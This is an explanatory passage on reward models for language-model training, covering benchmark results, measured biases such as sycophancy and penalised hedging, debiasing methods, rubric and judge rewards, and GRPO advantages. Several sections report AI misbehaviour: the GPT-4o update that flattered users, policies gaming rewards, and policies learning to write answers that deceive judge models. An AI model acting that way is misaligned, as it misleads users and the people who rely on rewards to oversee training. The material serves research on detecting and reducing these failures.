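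By 2025, the best released Skywork-Reward-V2 model, trained on the curated data described in the previous section, ordered 86.5% of hard pairs correctly. An experimental version, which also learned from discarded pairs with their labels reversed, reached 93.5%. The training data can't fully explain the improvement, because a model of the same size trained on the same 26 million pairs, but starting from Qwen3 instead of Llama 3.1, got only 70.1%.

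Liu and colleagues, who trained these models, take the smaller differences between easy, normal and hard accuracy as a sign that their data made the models less biased. A rough calculation suggests that most of the gain came from detecting errors better. Converting accuracy $p$ to log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, gives the 2024 model with the best average 1.08 on normal pairs and −0.14 on hard ones, a drop of 1.22 due to unfavorable style. The released 2025 model scores 2.94 and 1.86, a drop of 1.09. Style influences the newer model nearly as much, but its better detection of errors now usually outweighs that influence. These figures are averages over domains of very different difficulty, so the comparison is only approximate.

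The most recent results are no higher. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) compared several types of reward model, and the Qwen3-based Skywork model had the highest RM-Bench average, at 82.6%. Their own models, which predict a range of possible scores instead of one, averaged 68.8% and 68.1%. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it picks a winner. It averaged 81.3% over safety, math and code, with 91.3% in math but only about 61% in code. On normal chat pairs it scored 61.0%. It was not trained on chat, but the result shows that such pairs are still hard for a small model. Neither study reports accuracy on hard pairs separately.

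### Whether RM-Bench scores predict the trained policy

Liu and colleagues compared the RM-Bench scores of four reward models with the math, code and safety results of policies trained with those models using the algorithm PPO. The reward models differed only in their training data, 60,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets. The correlation between RM-Bench scores and policy results was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for the older benchmark RewardBench.

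Both p-values are consistent with 12 data points, presumably from four reward models on three kinds of task. With 12 independent points, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from about −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench. The intervals overlap so much that the experiment can't establish which benchmark predicts better. The evidence is weaker still because results for the same reward model aren't independent. The researchers also chose to use accuracy on hard pairs for math and safety but on normal pairs for code. They explain that code answers mostly share one style, but a different choice might have changed the correlation.

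In a narrower comparison that tested style directly, policies whose reward models were more accurate on hard chat pairs lost less of their score when the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto corrected for length and formatting. This is the desired result, but it too is based on only four reward models.

Researchers now also use the hard pairs to test for bias. *BiasReducer* (2026) combines them with a set of human votes against the longer or more heavily formatted answer, and with JudgeBiasBench, which covers biases including sycophancy, assertiveness and length.

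### Biases in current reward models

Reward models with high benchmark scores can still have these biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, including the Llama-based one that scored 86.5% on hard pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older, smaller model based on DeBERTa. They mostly used questions with known answers, so they could change one feature of a response without changing whether it was correct.

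To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues took grade-school math problems and generated a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias would choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not it was padded. The DeBERTa model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded, which is the familiar bias toward longer answers. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one. Padding makes an answer to a simple problem worse, but not worse than a wrong answer. The researchers suggest that curating training data to remove the preference for long answers overcorrected.

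One test for a bias against uncertainty added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. When the correct answer included this hedge, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored plainly stated wrong answers higher than hedged ones, although a confident error is more likely to mislead. A policy trained on such scores has an incentive to sound certain whether or not it is right.

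The sycophancy test added a suggested answer to the user's question, using only questions on which the reward model had ranked the correct answer highest without a suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored it in 24% (the Qwen-based Skywork model with 8 billion parameters) to 63% (DeBERTa) of cases, and the Allen Institute's model did so in 58%. When the user suggested the right answer, agreement should have been 100%, but it was between 84% and 96% for the three Skywork models, so a correct suggestion sometimes made them stop ranking the correct answer first.

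Accuracy also varied by between 2% and 28% depending on where the researchers placed the correct option in multiple-choice questions.

Fein and colleagues also found that rewards depend on which language model's style a response resembles. For each of ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, they measured how much more probable a response was under that model than under the other nine. They correlated this measure with the reward over 4,800 responses to real user prompts. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but for every reward model, some language models showed correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. A correlation of 0.4 corresponds to about 16% of the variation in how the reward model ranks responses.

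Reward models can favor or penalize the writing of particular language models, including models they were not built from. Some of this effect may reflect real quality, because answers that resemble a good model's writing may be better. But if style explains even part of it, a policy that writes in a favored style gets higher rewards for the same substance, and training pushes other policies toward that style.

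### What happens when developers correct a bias

Fein and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require retraining the reward model. To correct for length, they run padded and concise correct answers through the model and record its last internal state for each, a long list of numbers $h$ from which it computes the score. Subtracting the average state for concise answers from the average for padded ones gives a direction that stands for verbosity. After scaling this direction to length 1, which gives $p$, they remove it from the state of any new response before computing the score:

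$$
h'=h-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p
$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction and is 1 in most of the tests. If the score is a weighted sum $w\cdot h$, the correction changes it by $-\alpha(p\cdot h)(w\cdot p)$, where $w\cdot p$ is the weight the reward model puts on verbosity. This weight is positive in a model that favors long answers and negative in one that penalizes them, so the same formula corrects both biases.

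The correction reduced the length bias in both kinds of model. For DeBERTa, the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The same method reduced the bias against hedging in all five models and the position bias in three. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length correction and didn't change with the uncertainty correction. In best-of-64 sampling on math problems, the length correction raised the share of correct answers from 62.1% to 62.8%. The researchers didn't train a policy on the corrected scores.

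Full correction can make a reward model worse. In one test, answers stated low, medium or high confidence, and the researchers measured the correlation between the confidence level a model scored highest and whether it had ranked the correct answer first. Full correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in the Qwen-based Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the Llama-based one, which had already been using confidence sensibly. The method failed for sycophancy, where the researchers could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other damage.

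Other methods have a similar trade-off. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that existing corrections for length raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs but consistently lowered it on easy ones, where the more elaborate answer is also the right one. Its own method, which changes individual neurons, largely avoided that loss. *RightDiff* (2026) instead uses reward models that write out their judgments, and trains them to look for the differences that matter.

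Correcting one problem can also create another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using the Llama-based Skywork reward model, and in some runs subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the policy express more confidence and answer open-ended factual questions less accurately. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. In runs without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

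The researchers explain this as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence, another feature that the reward model scores highly. A simpler explanation may also apply, since hedges and qualifications add words and are easy to cut when longer responses are penalized. In either case, anyone who checked only length would have judged the correction a success.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove, more generally, that a benchmark made of fixed responses can't show whether a correction removes a bias or shifts it to another feature. This holds even with perfect labels, because the shift appears only in the newly trained policy's responses. They reviewed 30 published studies of such corrections, and none reported the evidence needed to tell the two apart. They recommend training a policy or selecting responses with the corrected reward, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy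 together with correctness.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

A bias of this kind reached ChatGPT's users through an update to GPT-4o completed on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. Its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

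OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. The company wrote that it trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the combined effect of this and other changes was to weaken the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, since it sometimes favors agreeable answers.

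OpenAI gave no weights, but a made-up example shows how changing them can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.3 above a flattering one, and the ratings signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the frank answer leads by 0.22. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.02 and training starts to favor it, even though each signal's scores are the same as before.

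If many users give more thumbs-up to flattery, collecting more ratings would not have helped. The same problem affected OpenAI's checks before release. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and the standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

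### The goblins

After GPT-5.1 launched, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" became 52% more common. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", a personality users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

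During training, a separate reward signal encouraged the playful Nerdy style. OpenAI compared answers to the same problem with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the signal tended to score answers with those words higher. OpenAI doesn't say how large the difference was, or whether the signal came from a reward model trained on comparisons. But even a small difference between otherwise similar answers is enough to influence training if it is consistent.

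The habit then spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt. During training, mentions increased in those responses by nearly the same proportion as in Nerdy ones. OpenAI also found many examples containing the two words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It describes a loop in which a model picks up a rewarded habit, its answers become training data, and the next round of training strengthens the habit.

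OpenAI notes that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless, even charming. The problem was how often it appeared, which a reward model can't detect when it scores one response at a time. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins.

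## Reward models that write judgments or check criteria

A reward model that outputs only a number gives no reason for it, so developers may not notice a bias until a policy has learned it. Two other kinds of reward model reveal more about how they reach a score. A generative reward model is a language model that writes a judgment before giving a verdict, and a rubric reward is the weighted share of written criteria that a response meets. Both can catch errors that a plain score misses. But policy training still needs one number per response, and responses of similar quality often get the same number.

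### Three forms of reward model

The scalar reward model of the earlier sections ends in a layer that outputs a single number. A generative reward model keeps the language model's original last layer and answers in words. Usually it reads a prompt $x$ and two responses, labeled A and B, and training raises the probability of the letter $l$ that labelers chose:

$$
L=-\log \pi_\phi(l\mid x,y_A,y_B)
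$$

Most recent versions write out their reasoning before giving the letter. As Su and colleagues explain, developers usually train this reasoning by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends only on whether the final verdict matches the human label. Other generative models grade one response at a time, for example from 0 to 9.

A rubric reward starts from a list of yes/no criteria, often written for a specific prompt. A language model checks the response against each criterion, and a formula combines the results.

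| Form | Input | Output | Possible scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Prompt and one response | A number | Practically unlimited |
| Generative, single response | Prompt and one response | Reasoning and a grade | One per grade, such as 10 |
| Generative, pair | Prompt and two responses | Reasoning and a winner | Two: win or lose |
| Rubric | Prompt, one response and K criteria | K yes/no answers | K + 1 if all criteria count equally |

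The scalar model has the finest scale, but that only helps if small gaps mean something.

### The rubric formula and its ties

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use the standard formula. If $c_j$ is 1 when response $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion, the reward is

$$
r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}
$$

In their experiments, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, based on a reference answer. It labeled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, which the researchers weighted 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They phrased pitfalls so that a response earns credit for avoiding the mistake.

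A rubric for the question about Schrödinger's cat might have four criteria:

- The answer connects the cat to superposition (Essential, 1.0).
- It presents the cat as a thought experiment (Important, 0.7).
- It mentions what happens when someone opens the box (Optional, 0.3).
- It avoids claiming that anyone carried out the experiment (Pitfall, 0.9).

The weights add up to 2.9. An answer that uses "entanglement" instead of "superposition" but meets the other criteria scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66, while a fully correct answer scores 1. If the judge detects the wrong word, the rubric separates the two answers by 0.34. A padded closing clause adds nothing to the score. But if two correct answers meet all four criteria and one explains the idea far more clearly, both score exactly 1, and the tie gives the policy no training signal to favor the clearer one.

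The same formula can also give a right answer and a wrong one the same score. A correct answer that leaves out the Important and Optional points loses 1.0 in weight and scores 0.66, the same as the answer with the wrong word. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation, because a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. It describes an alternative that gives credit for a group of criteria only when a response meets all of them.

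Letting the judge give partial credit breaks some ties but distorts the criteria's weights. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may separate good responses from bad by a wide margin on one criterion and a narrow one on another. If it gives good and bad responses 0.9 and 0.1 on the first criterion but 0.6 and 0.4 on the second, the first counts four times as much, even though the developer weighted them equally.

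Developers can also skip the formula, show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one grade from 1 to 10. This worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 medical prompts and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics by physicians. The policy scored 23.9% when the judge had neither a rubric nor a reference answer, 31.7% with only the reference answer, 32.0% with a rubric written without a reference answer, and 35.9% with a rubric based on one. The rubric and the reference answer each added about 8 points alone and 12 together. HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, which probably favors policies trained with them.

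### From a written judgment to a number

Grades are a coarse signal because a judge using a nine-point scale will often give two responses the same grade. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) took the most probable grade from two older models and found that GPT-4o tied 17% of RewardBench pairs and Llama-3.1-8B tied 35%.

Much of the lost information is still in the probabilities the judge gives each grade. Suppose a judge gives the first response a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and the second a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The most probable grade is 7 for both, but the average grades are 7.4 and 6.6. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that averages can separate responses that share a most probable grade. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's test, the average grade picked the better response in 72% of GPT-4o's ties and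 69% of Llama's. Using the average raised overall accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama.

Those judges graded without reasoning first. When GPT-4o wrote a short explanation before the grade, the spread of its probabilities fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale of 0 to 1, so the average had less information to recover. Llama's accuracy using the average grade was 79.3% without an explanation and 72.7% with one.

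A pairwise judge has a similar problem. The reward for a sampled response is usually the probability that the judge names it the winner over a reference response from the same policy. But once the judge has written that response A is better, it is almost certain to output the letter A. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a generative model that reasons about a single response and then labels it. The probability of a positive label was below 0.1 in 42.3% of cases and above 0.9 in 46.0%. Two good responses would both get a reward near 1, even if one was better.

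Even a probability in the middle of the range reflects the judge's confidence and doesn't measure quality directly. A judge can assign high confidence to a trivial difference.

### RRC: rewards built from rankings

In *RRC* (ranking-based reward construction), Wang and colleagues trained a scalar and a generative reward model from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the same 40,500 preference labels. The generative model ranked pairs much more accurately on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, whose pairs require knowledge or reasoning to judge. Some of that advantage may come from annotators' written explanations, which only the generative model was trained on.

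Most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers used the two models to train policies. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares a policy's answers with a fixed set of reference answers, the policy trained with the scalar model won 30.5% of comparisons and the one trained with the generative model's probabilities won 31.4%. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the figures were 33.2% and 35.8%, but the policy trained with the generative model scored 0.8 to 1.5 points lower on three of the other four benchmarks.

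The researchers' diagnosis is that generative models learn to compare responses, while reinforcement learning algorithms need a score for each one. They argue that a good reward has to put responses in the right order and also make the gaps between rewards proportional to the gaps in quality. Their solution ignores the probabilities and counts wins instead, in one of two ways:

1. In self-competitive ranking, the judge compares every pair of responses in the group that the policy sampled for a prompt. Each response earns 0.1 points per win. A group of eight takes 28 comparisons.
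2. In anchor-guided ranking, the judge compares each response with a fixed set of anchors, which are responses that a reference policy wrote before training. Eight responses and eight anchors take 64 comparisons.

Both methods can repeat each comparison eight times and take a majority vote. In self-competitive ranking, the verdicts may still contradict each other, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The researchers then look for the ranking that agrees with the most votes.

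They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with each kind of reward, using 8-billion-parameter reward models:

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 | – |
| Scalar score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 | 8.2 |
| Generative, probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 | 10.5 |
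| Generative, self-competitive | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 | 13.2 |
| Self-competitive with voting | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 57.3 | 47.4 | 15.2 |
| Generative, anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 | 10.6 |
| Anchors with voting | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 | 11.8 |

Both ranking methods beat the probability reward on every benchmark, including MATH-500, which tests for correct answers rather than a judge's preference. The differences between the two ranking methods are too small to choose between them. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so sampling alone makes each win rate uncertain by nearly 2 points. Anchors only reduce the number of comparisons when there are fewer than about half as many anchors as sampled responses. That wasn't the case in this setup, so the shorter training time with anchors must have another cause.

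Extra computation doesn't explain the gains. In a test with 3-billion-parameter reward models, the researchers gave the probability method as many judgments as the ranking methods. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 32.8% with a majority vote and 30.1% with averaged probabilities, compared with 36.4% for self-competitive ranking and 35.8% for anchors. A likely reason is that comparing a response with seven or eight different responses reveals more than comparing it repeatedly with one.

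The claim that win counts reflect the size of quality gaps is weaker. Suppose four responses have true qualities of 9, 8.9, 5 and 1. If the judge ranks them consistently, they win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons with each other, so the gap of 0.1 between the top two counts as much as the gap of 3.9 below them. Noisy verdicts would shrink the first gap on average, because the judge would sometimes reverse the top two, but voting and the search for a consistent ranking remove that noise. Comparing responses with anchors reflects the gaps better. Against anchors of quality 2, 4, 6 and 8, the four responses win 4, 4, 2 and 0 comparisons.

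The tie between the top two responses in that result also shows the weakness of anchors. Anchors stay fixed during training to keep the standard constant, so as the policy improves, more of its responses will beat every anchor and earn the same reward. Using many more anchors didn't help in the paper's tests, where performance leveled off or fell slightly at 256.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

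Both ranking methods depend on the judge's verdicts, and a judge can pick the better response without identifying what makes it better. With only two possible verdicts, a random guess is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models often gave the correct preference with a flawed critique but rarely reached a correct answer to a math problem by invalid reasoning, because a math problem has many possible wrong answers.

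In an example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for ads for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human expert preferred the second response because the first left out the product's name, used hashtags and went over the limit. The expert also noted that the second response left out a required idea. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same response, but it listed the heading "Under 100 Characters", the emoji and the clear labels as strengths, and never checked the length. The larger o3 found three of the expert's four points.

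To measure this, the researchers broke human explanations into separate reasons and had each model list its own top five. A language model then matched the two lists, using each reason at most once. Rationale consistency is the average share of human reasons that a model recovers. The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4, and o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3 even though their verdicts were about equally accurate. A valid reason that the annotator didn't write down earns no credit, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of a model's reasons are wrong.

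Training on verdicts alone made the reasoning worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Multiplying the reward for a correct verdict by a score for how well the reasons matched the human ones raised consistency to 0.37 and almost eliminated one-sided praise. Most of the improvement didn't carry over to creative-writing data from other annotators, where consistency rose only from 0.24 to 0.25.

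Better reasons led to better verdicts. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 87.1% accuracy on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 84.9% and 75.7% after training on verdicts alone. A policy trained with the improved reward model scored 69.1% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only model. On that benchmark's hard prompts, the two policies scored 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

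In *RightDiff*, the reward model begins each judgment by listing the differences between two responses and marking each as material or immaterial. It turns the material ones into criteria, judges both responses on each criterion, and then picks a winner. For the training examples, a teacher model wrote the criteria from the list of differences without seeing the full responses, which made it harder to invent criteria that favored one of them.

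The reward again multiplies the verdict's correctness by how well its evidence matches the reference evidence. When the reward left out the evidence match, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct verdicts that lacked matching evidence from 11.5% to 21.6%. With the match included, the share fell to 5.1%. Training on verdicts alone raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.2% to 85.4% but lowered it on RM-Bench from 73.5% to 71.8%, a drop that testing only on RewardBench would have missed. The full method reached 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench. However, AI models wrote the reference evidence, so some verdicts may count as unsupported only because their evidence disagrees with those models.

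The effect on policies was smaller. The researchers used the 8-billion-parameter version to label pairs for direct preference optimization of a Qwen model. The Qwen model's win rate rose from 51.3% to 56.4% on Arena-Hard, and from 36.2% to 42.5% on AlpacaEval with a correction for length. With labels from a scalar Skywork model, the win rates were 55.1% and 41.5%. Direct preference optimization requires only a winner for each pair, so this test avoids the problem of turning verdicts into scores.

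### Building a rubric from a single question

Language models can write a rubric from the user's question alone, but they often include criteria that don't matter. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is Canberra. The rubric has one criterion for correctness and two for style, all weighted equally. A plain correct answer meets one criterion and scores 0.33, while a wrong answer in the preferred style meets two and scores 0.67.

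Reading a rubric is a poor way to find such faults. The researchers had a language model add a plausible but harmful criterion to standard rubrics, then asked other models which version was better. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash saw only the text of the rubrics, it chose the original in 40% of HealthBench cases. When it compared responses written to satisfy each version, it chose the original in 91%.

Their method therefore tests each proposed criterion on responses. It starts with an empty rubric and repeats these steps for up to ten rounds:

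1. A model proposes a new criterion, or splits an existing one into parts.
2. A model writes a response that meets the whole rubric, including the new criterion, then edits it as little as possible so that it fails only that criterion.
3. A model writes the best response it can that fails the new criterion, then edits it to meet the criterion.
4. A judge compares the two responses in each pair. The criterion stays only if the response that meets it wins both times.

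The third step matters because the edit in the second step often damages a response. For example, suppose a multiple-choice question asks which number is prime, and a proposed criterion requires the answer to check the options in at least two steps. Removing those steps from a good answer leaves only a letter, which looks worse. But a response written from scratch can explain in one step that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Adding a second step doesn't improve that response, so the method rejects the criterion.

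Yang and colleagues' rubrics averaged 79.2% accuracy over nine test sets from JudgeBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench. Rubrics that a model wrote in one pass averaged 71.1%, and ChaseTail, which refines rubrics by comparing excellent responses, averaged 76.0%. When Yang and colleagues left out the responses written from scratch, their rubrics' accuracy fell to 76.1%.

They also trained three policies with GRPO on rubric rewards. These are the win rates, with corrections for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard:

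| Policy | Benchmark | Before training | One-pass rubrics | ChaseTail | Rubrics on Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | AlpacaEval 2 | 16.7% | 18.8% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Arena-Hard | 27.6% | 29.5% | 31.9% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval 2 | 29.1% | 31.9% | 35.7% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Arena-Hard | 53.4% | 55.2% | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | AlpacaEval 2 | 40.2% | 42.2% | 43.7% | 44.0% |
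| Qwen3-4B | Arena-Hard | 72.2% | 73.6% | 73.7% | 74.8% |

The new rubrics gave the best result in all six rows, but for Qwen3-4B, the strongest policy, they led ChaseTail by only 0.2 and 1.2 points. The experiment shows that better rubrics train better policies, but it included no scalar reward model for comparison.

The method checks whether a criterion improves a response, but not whether the policy's responses differ on it. A useful criterion that every sampled response already meets adds the same amount to every score. Yang and colleagues prove that their comparison picks the same rubric as full training would, but the proof assumes that training ends with a policy that meets every criterion. Every response from such a policy would score 1, so the rubric would provide no further training signal.

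### Cost, interpretability and gaming

A scalar model needs the least computing power of the three, since it reads each response once and writes nothing. A reasoning judge may need as much as the policy. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 32 GPUs to train a policy and another 32 to run its judge. The computing power needed for a rubric depends on how the judge applies it. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt, so checking ten criteria separately would take 160 judgments, while giving each response one overall grade takes 16. Yang and colleagues' method also requires building a rubric for every question.

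Rubrics are the easiest to inspect and correct, because a developer can see which criterion a response failed and change that criterion's weight. A single grade for the whole rubric doesn't show which criteria failed. A generative model's explanation is easy to read but may have little to do with what makes the chosen response better, as o3-mini's praise for emoji shows. A scalar score comes with no explanation, so developers have to look for its biases with tests like those of Fein and colleagues.

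Policies can game all three forms. Liu and colleagues trained small judges to imitate a larger gold judge, then used them to train policies. When the small judges didn't reason, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward fell, and giving them rubrics didn't solve the problem. When they did reason, the gold reward stayed high, but partly because the policies had learned to write answers that deceive language-model judges, including the gold one. Reasoning made a much larger difference here than in the first *RRC* comparison. This may be because these judges learned from the gold judge's reasoning, which the researchers found essential, and gave averaged grades instead of near-certain verdicts.

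*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* describes rubric rewards as less prone to over-optimization than scores from preference reward models. That is plausible, because a rubric score can't exceed 1 and extra length doesn't raise it unless a criterion rewards length. But the score doesn't reflect qualities that the criteria leave out, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as a proxy like any other. Policies can also exploit the judge that checks the criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reduces that risk by using code to check criteria with a definite answer, such as an option letter or a time, and a language model only for the rest.

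## How gaps between scores drive the policy's learning

Scalar models, written judgments and rubrics must all produce one number per response. Policy gradient training uses that number only by comparing it with the scores of the policy's other responses to the same prompt. A reward model that ranks every response correctly can still be a poor training signal if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy writes.

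### Why only differences between scores count

Leave the KL penalty aside for a moment. For a prompt $x$, training tries to raise the policy's average score, $V=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]$. The gradient of $V$ is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises it fastest:

$$
\nabla V=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]
$$

The factor $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ is the direction that makes response $y$ more probable. Its average over the policy's own responses is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and one response can only gain what others lose. Subtracting any number $b$ from every score therefore leaves the gradient unchanged:

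$$
\nabla V=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]
$$

If every response has the same score, choosing that score as $b$ makes the gradient zero, whether the score is 0 or 100.

The formula is simplest for a tabular policy, an idealized model with a separate adjustable number for each possible response. The higher the number, the more probable the response. Razin and colleagues derive the gradient for the number that belongs to response $y$:

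$$
\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-V\big)
$$

Training makes a response more probable if it scores above the policy's average, but the probability changes slowly if the policy rarely writes that response. A KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ replaces the reward $r$ with $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_0$ is the initial one. At the start of training the two policies are the same, so the penalized reward equals $r$.

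A real language model has far too many possible responses to compute these averages, so the algorithm samples a group of $n$ responses and uses the group's average score $\bar r$ as the baseline. Each response's advantage is then its average gap to the members of the group:

$$
A_i=r_i-\bar r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(r_i-r_j)
$$

RLOO compares each response's reward with the average of the others rather than with the group mean $\bar r$, which only multiplies the advantages by $n/(n-1)$ for a group of $n$ responses. GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation $s$ of the group's rewards, so its group-relative advantage is $(r_i-\bar r)/s$. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives this formula and the one for Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division.

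### What dividing by the standard deviation does

The division makes a large difference when scores are close:

| Scores of four responses | Advantages | Advantages divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.52, 0.52 | −0.01, −0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.90, 0.90 | −0.40, −0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |

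Equal scores give no update with either formula. The group in the last row pushes the policy 40 times as hard as the group in the second row without the division, and equally hard with it. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which gives 0.87 instead of 1.) *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two responses per prompt, the division keeps only the sign of the gap. The higher-scoring response gets 1 and the other gets −1, whether the scores differ by 0.001 or by 10.

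If the gap of 0.02 reflects a real difference in quality, the division helps, because the policy can learn from a difference that would otherwise hardly affect it. If the gap comes from noise or a slight preference for longer answers, the division magnifies it just as much. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes this problem in training image generators, where a reward model may give nearly identical scores to all the images for a prompt. The paper calls the magnified difference an "illusory advantage" and argues that it leads to reward hacking, where the policy exploits flaws in the reward.

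A small term that a developer adds on purpose can cause the same trouble. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and each token subtracts 0.0001 points. If all four answers to a hard problem are wrong, their scores differ only by the length penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the 0.0001, so training pushes the policy toward shorter wrong answers as strongly as it would with a penalty 1,000 times larger. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) describes earlier work in which this cancellation made training collapse. Removing the division, or dropping groups in which every answer fails, could prevent the collapse.

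Scalar reward models rarely give two responses exactly the same score, so after the division nearly every group produces an update, meaningful or not. Rewards with only a few possible values can give a whole group the same score, which leaves no signal to learn from. *PAPO* (2026) measured this while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The share of responses with zero advantage, because their group was all right or all wrong, rose from about 40% to 69% during training. Accuracy leveled off at the same time, though that alone doesn't prove the missing signal was the cause.

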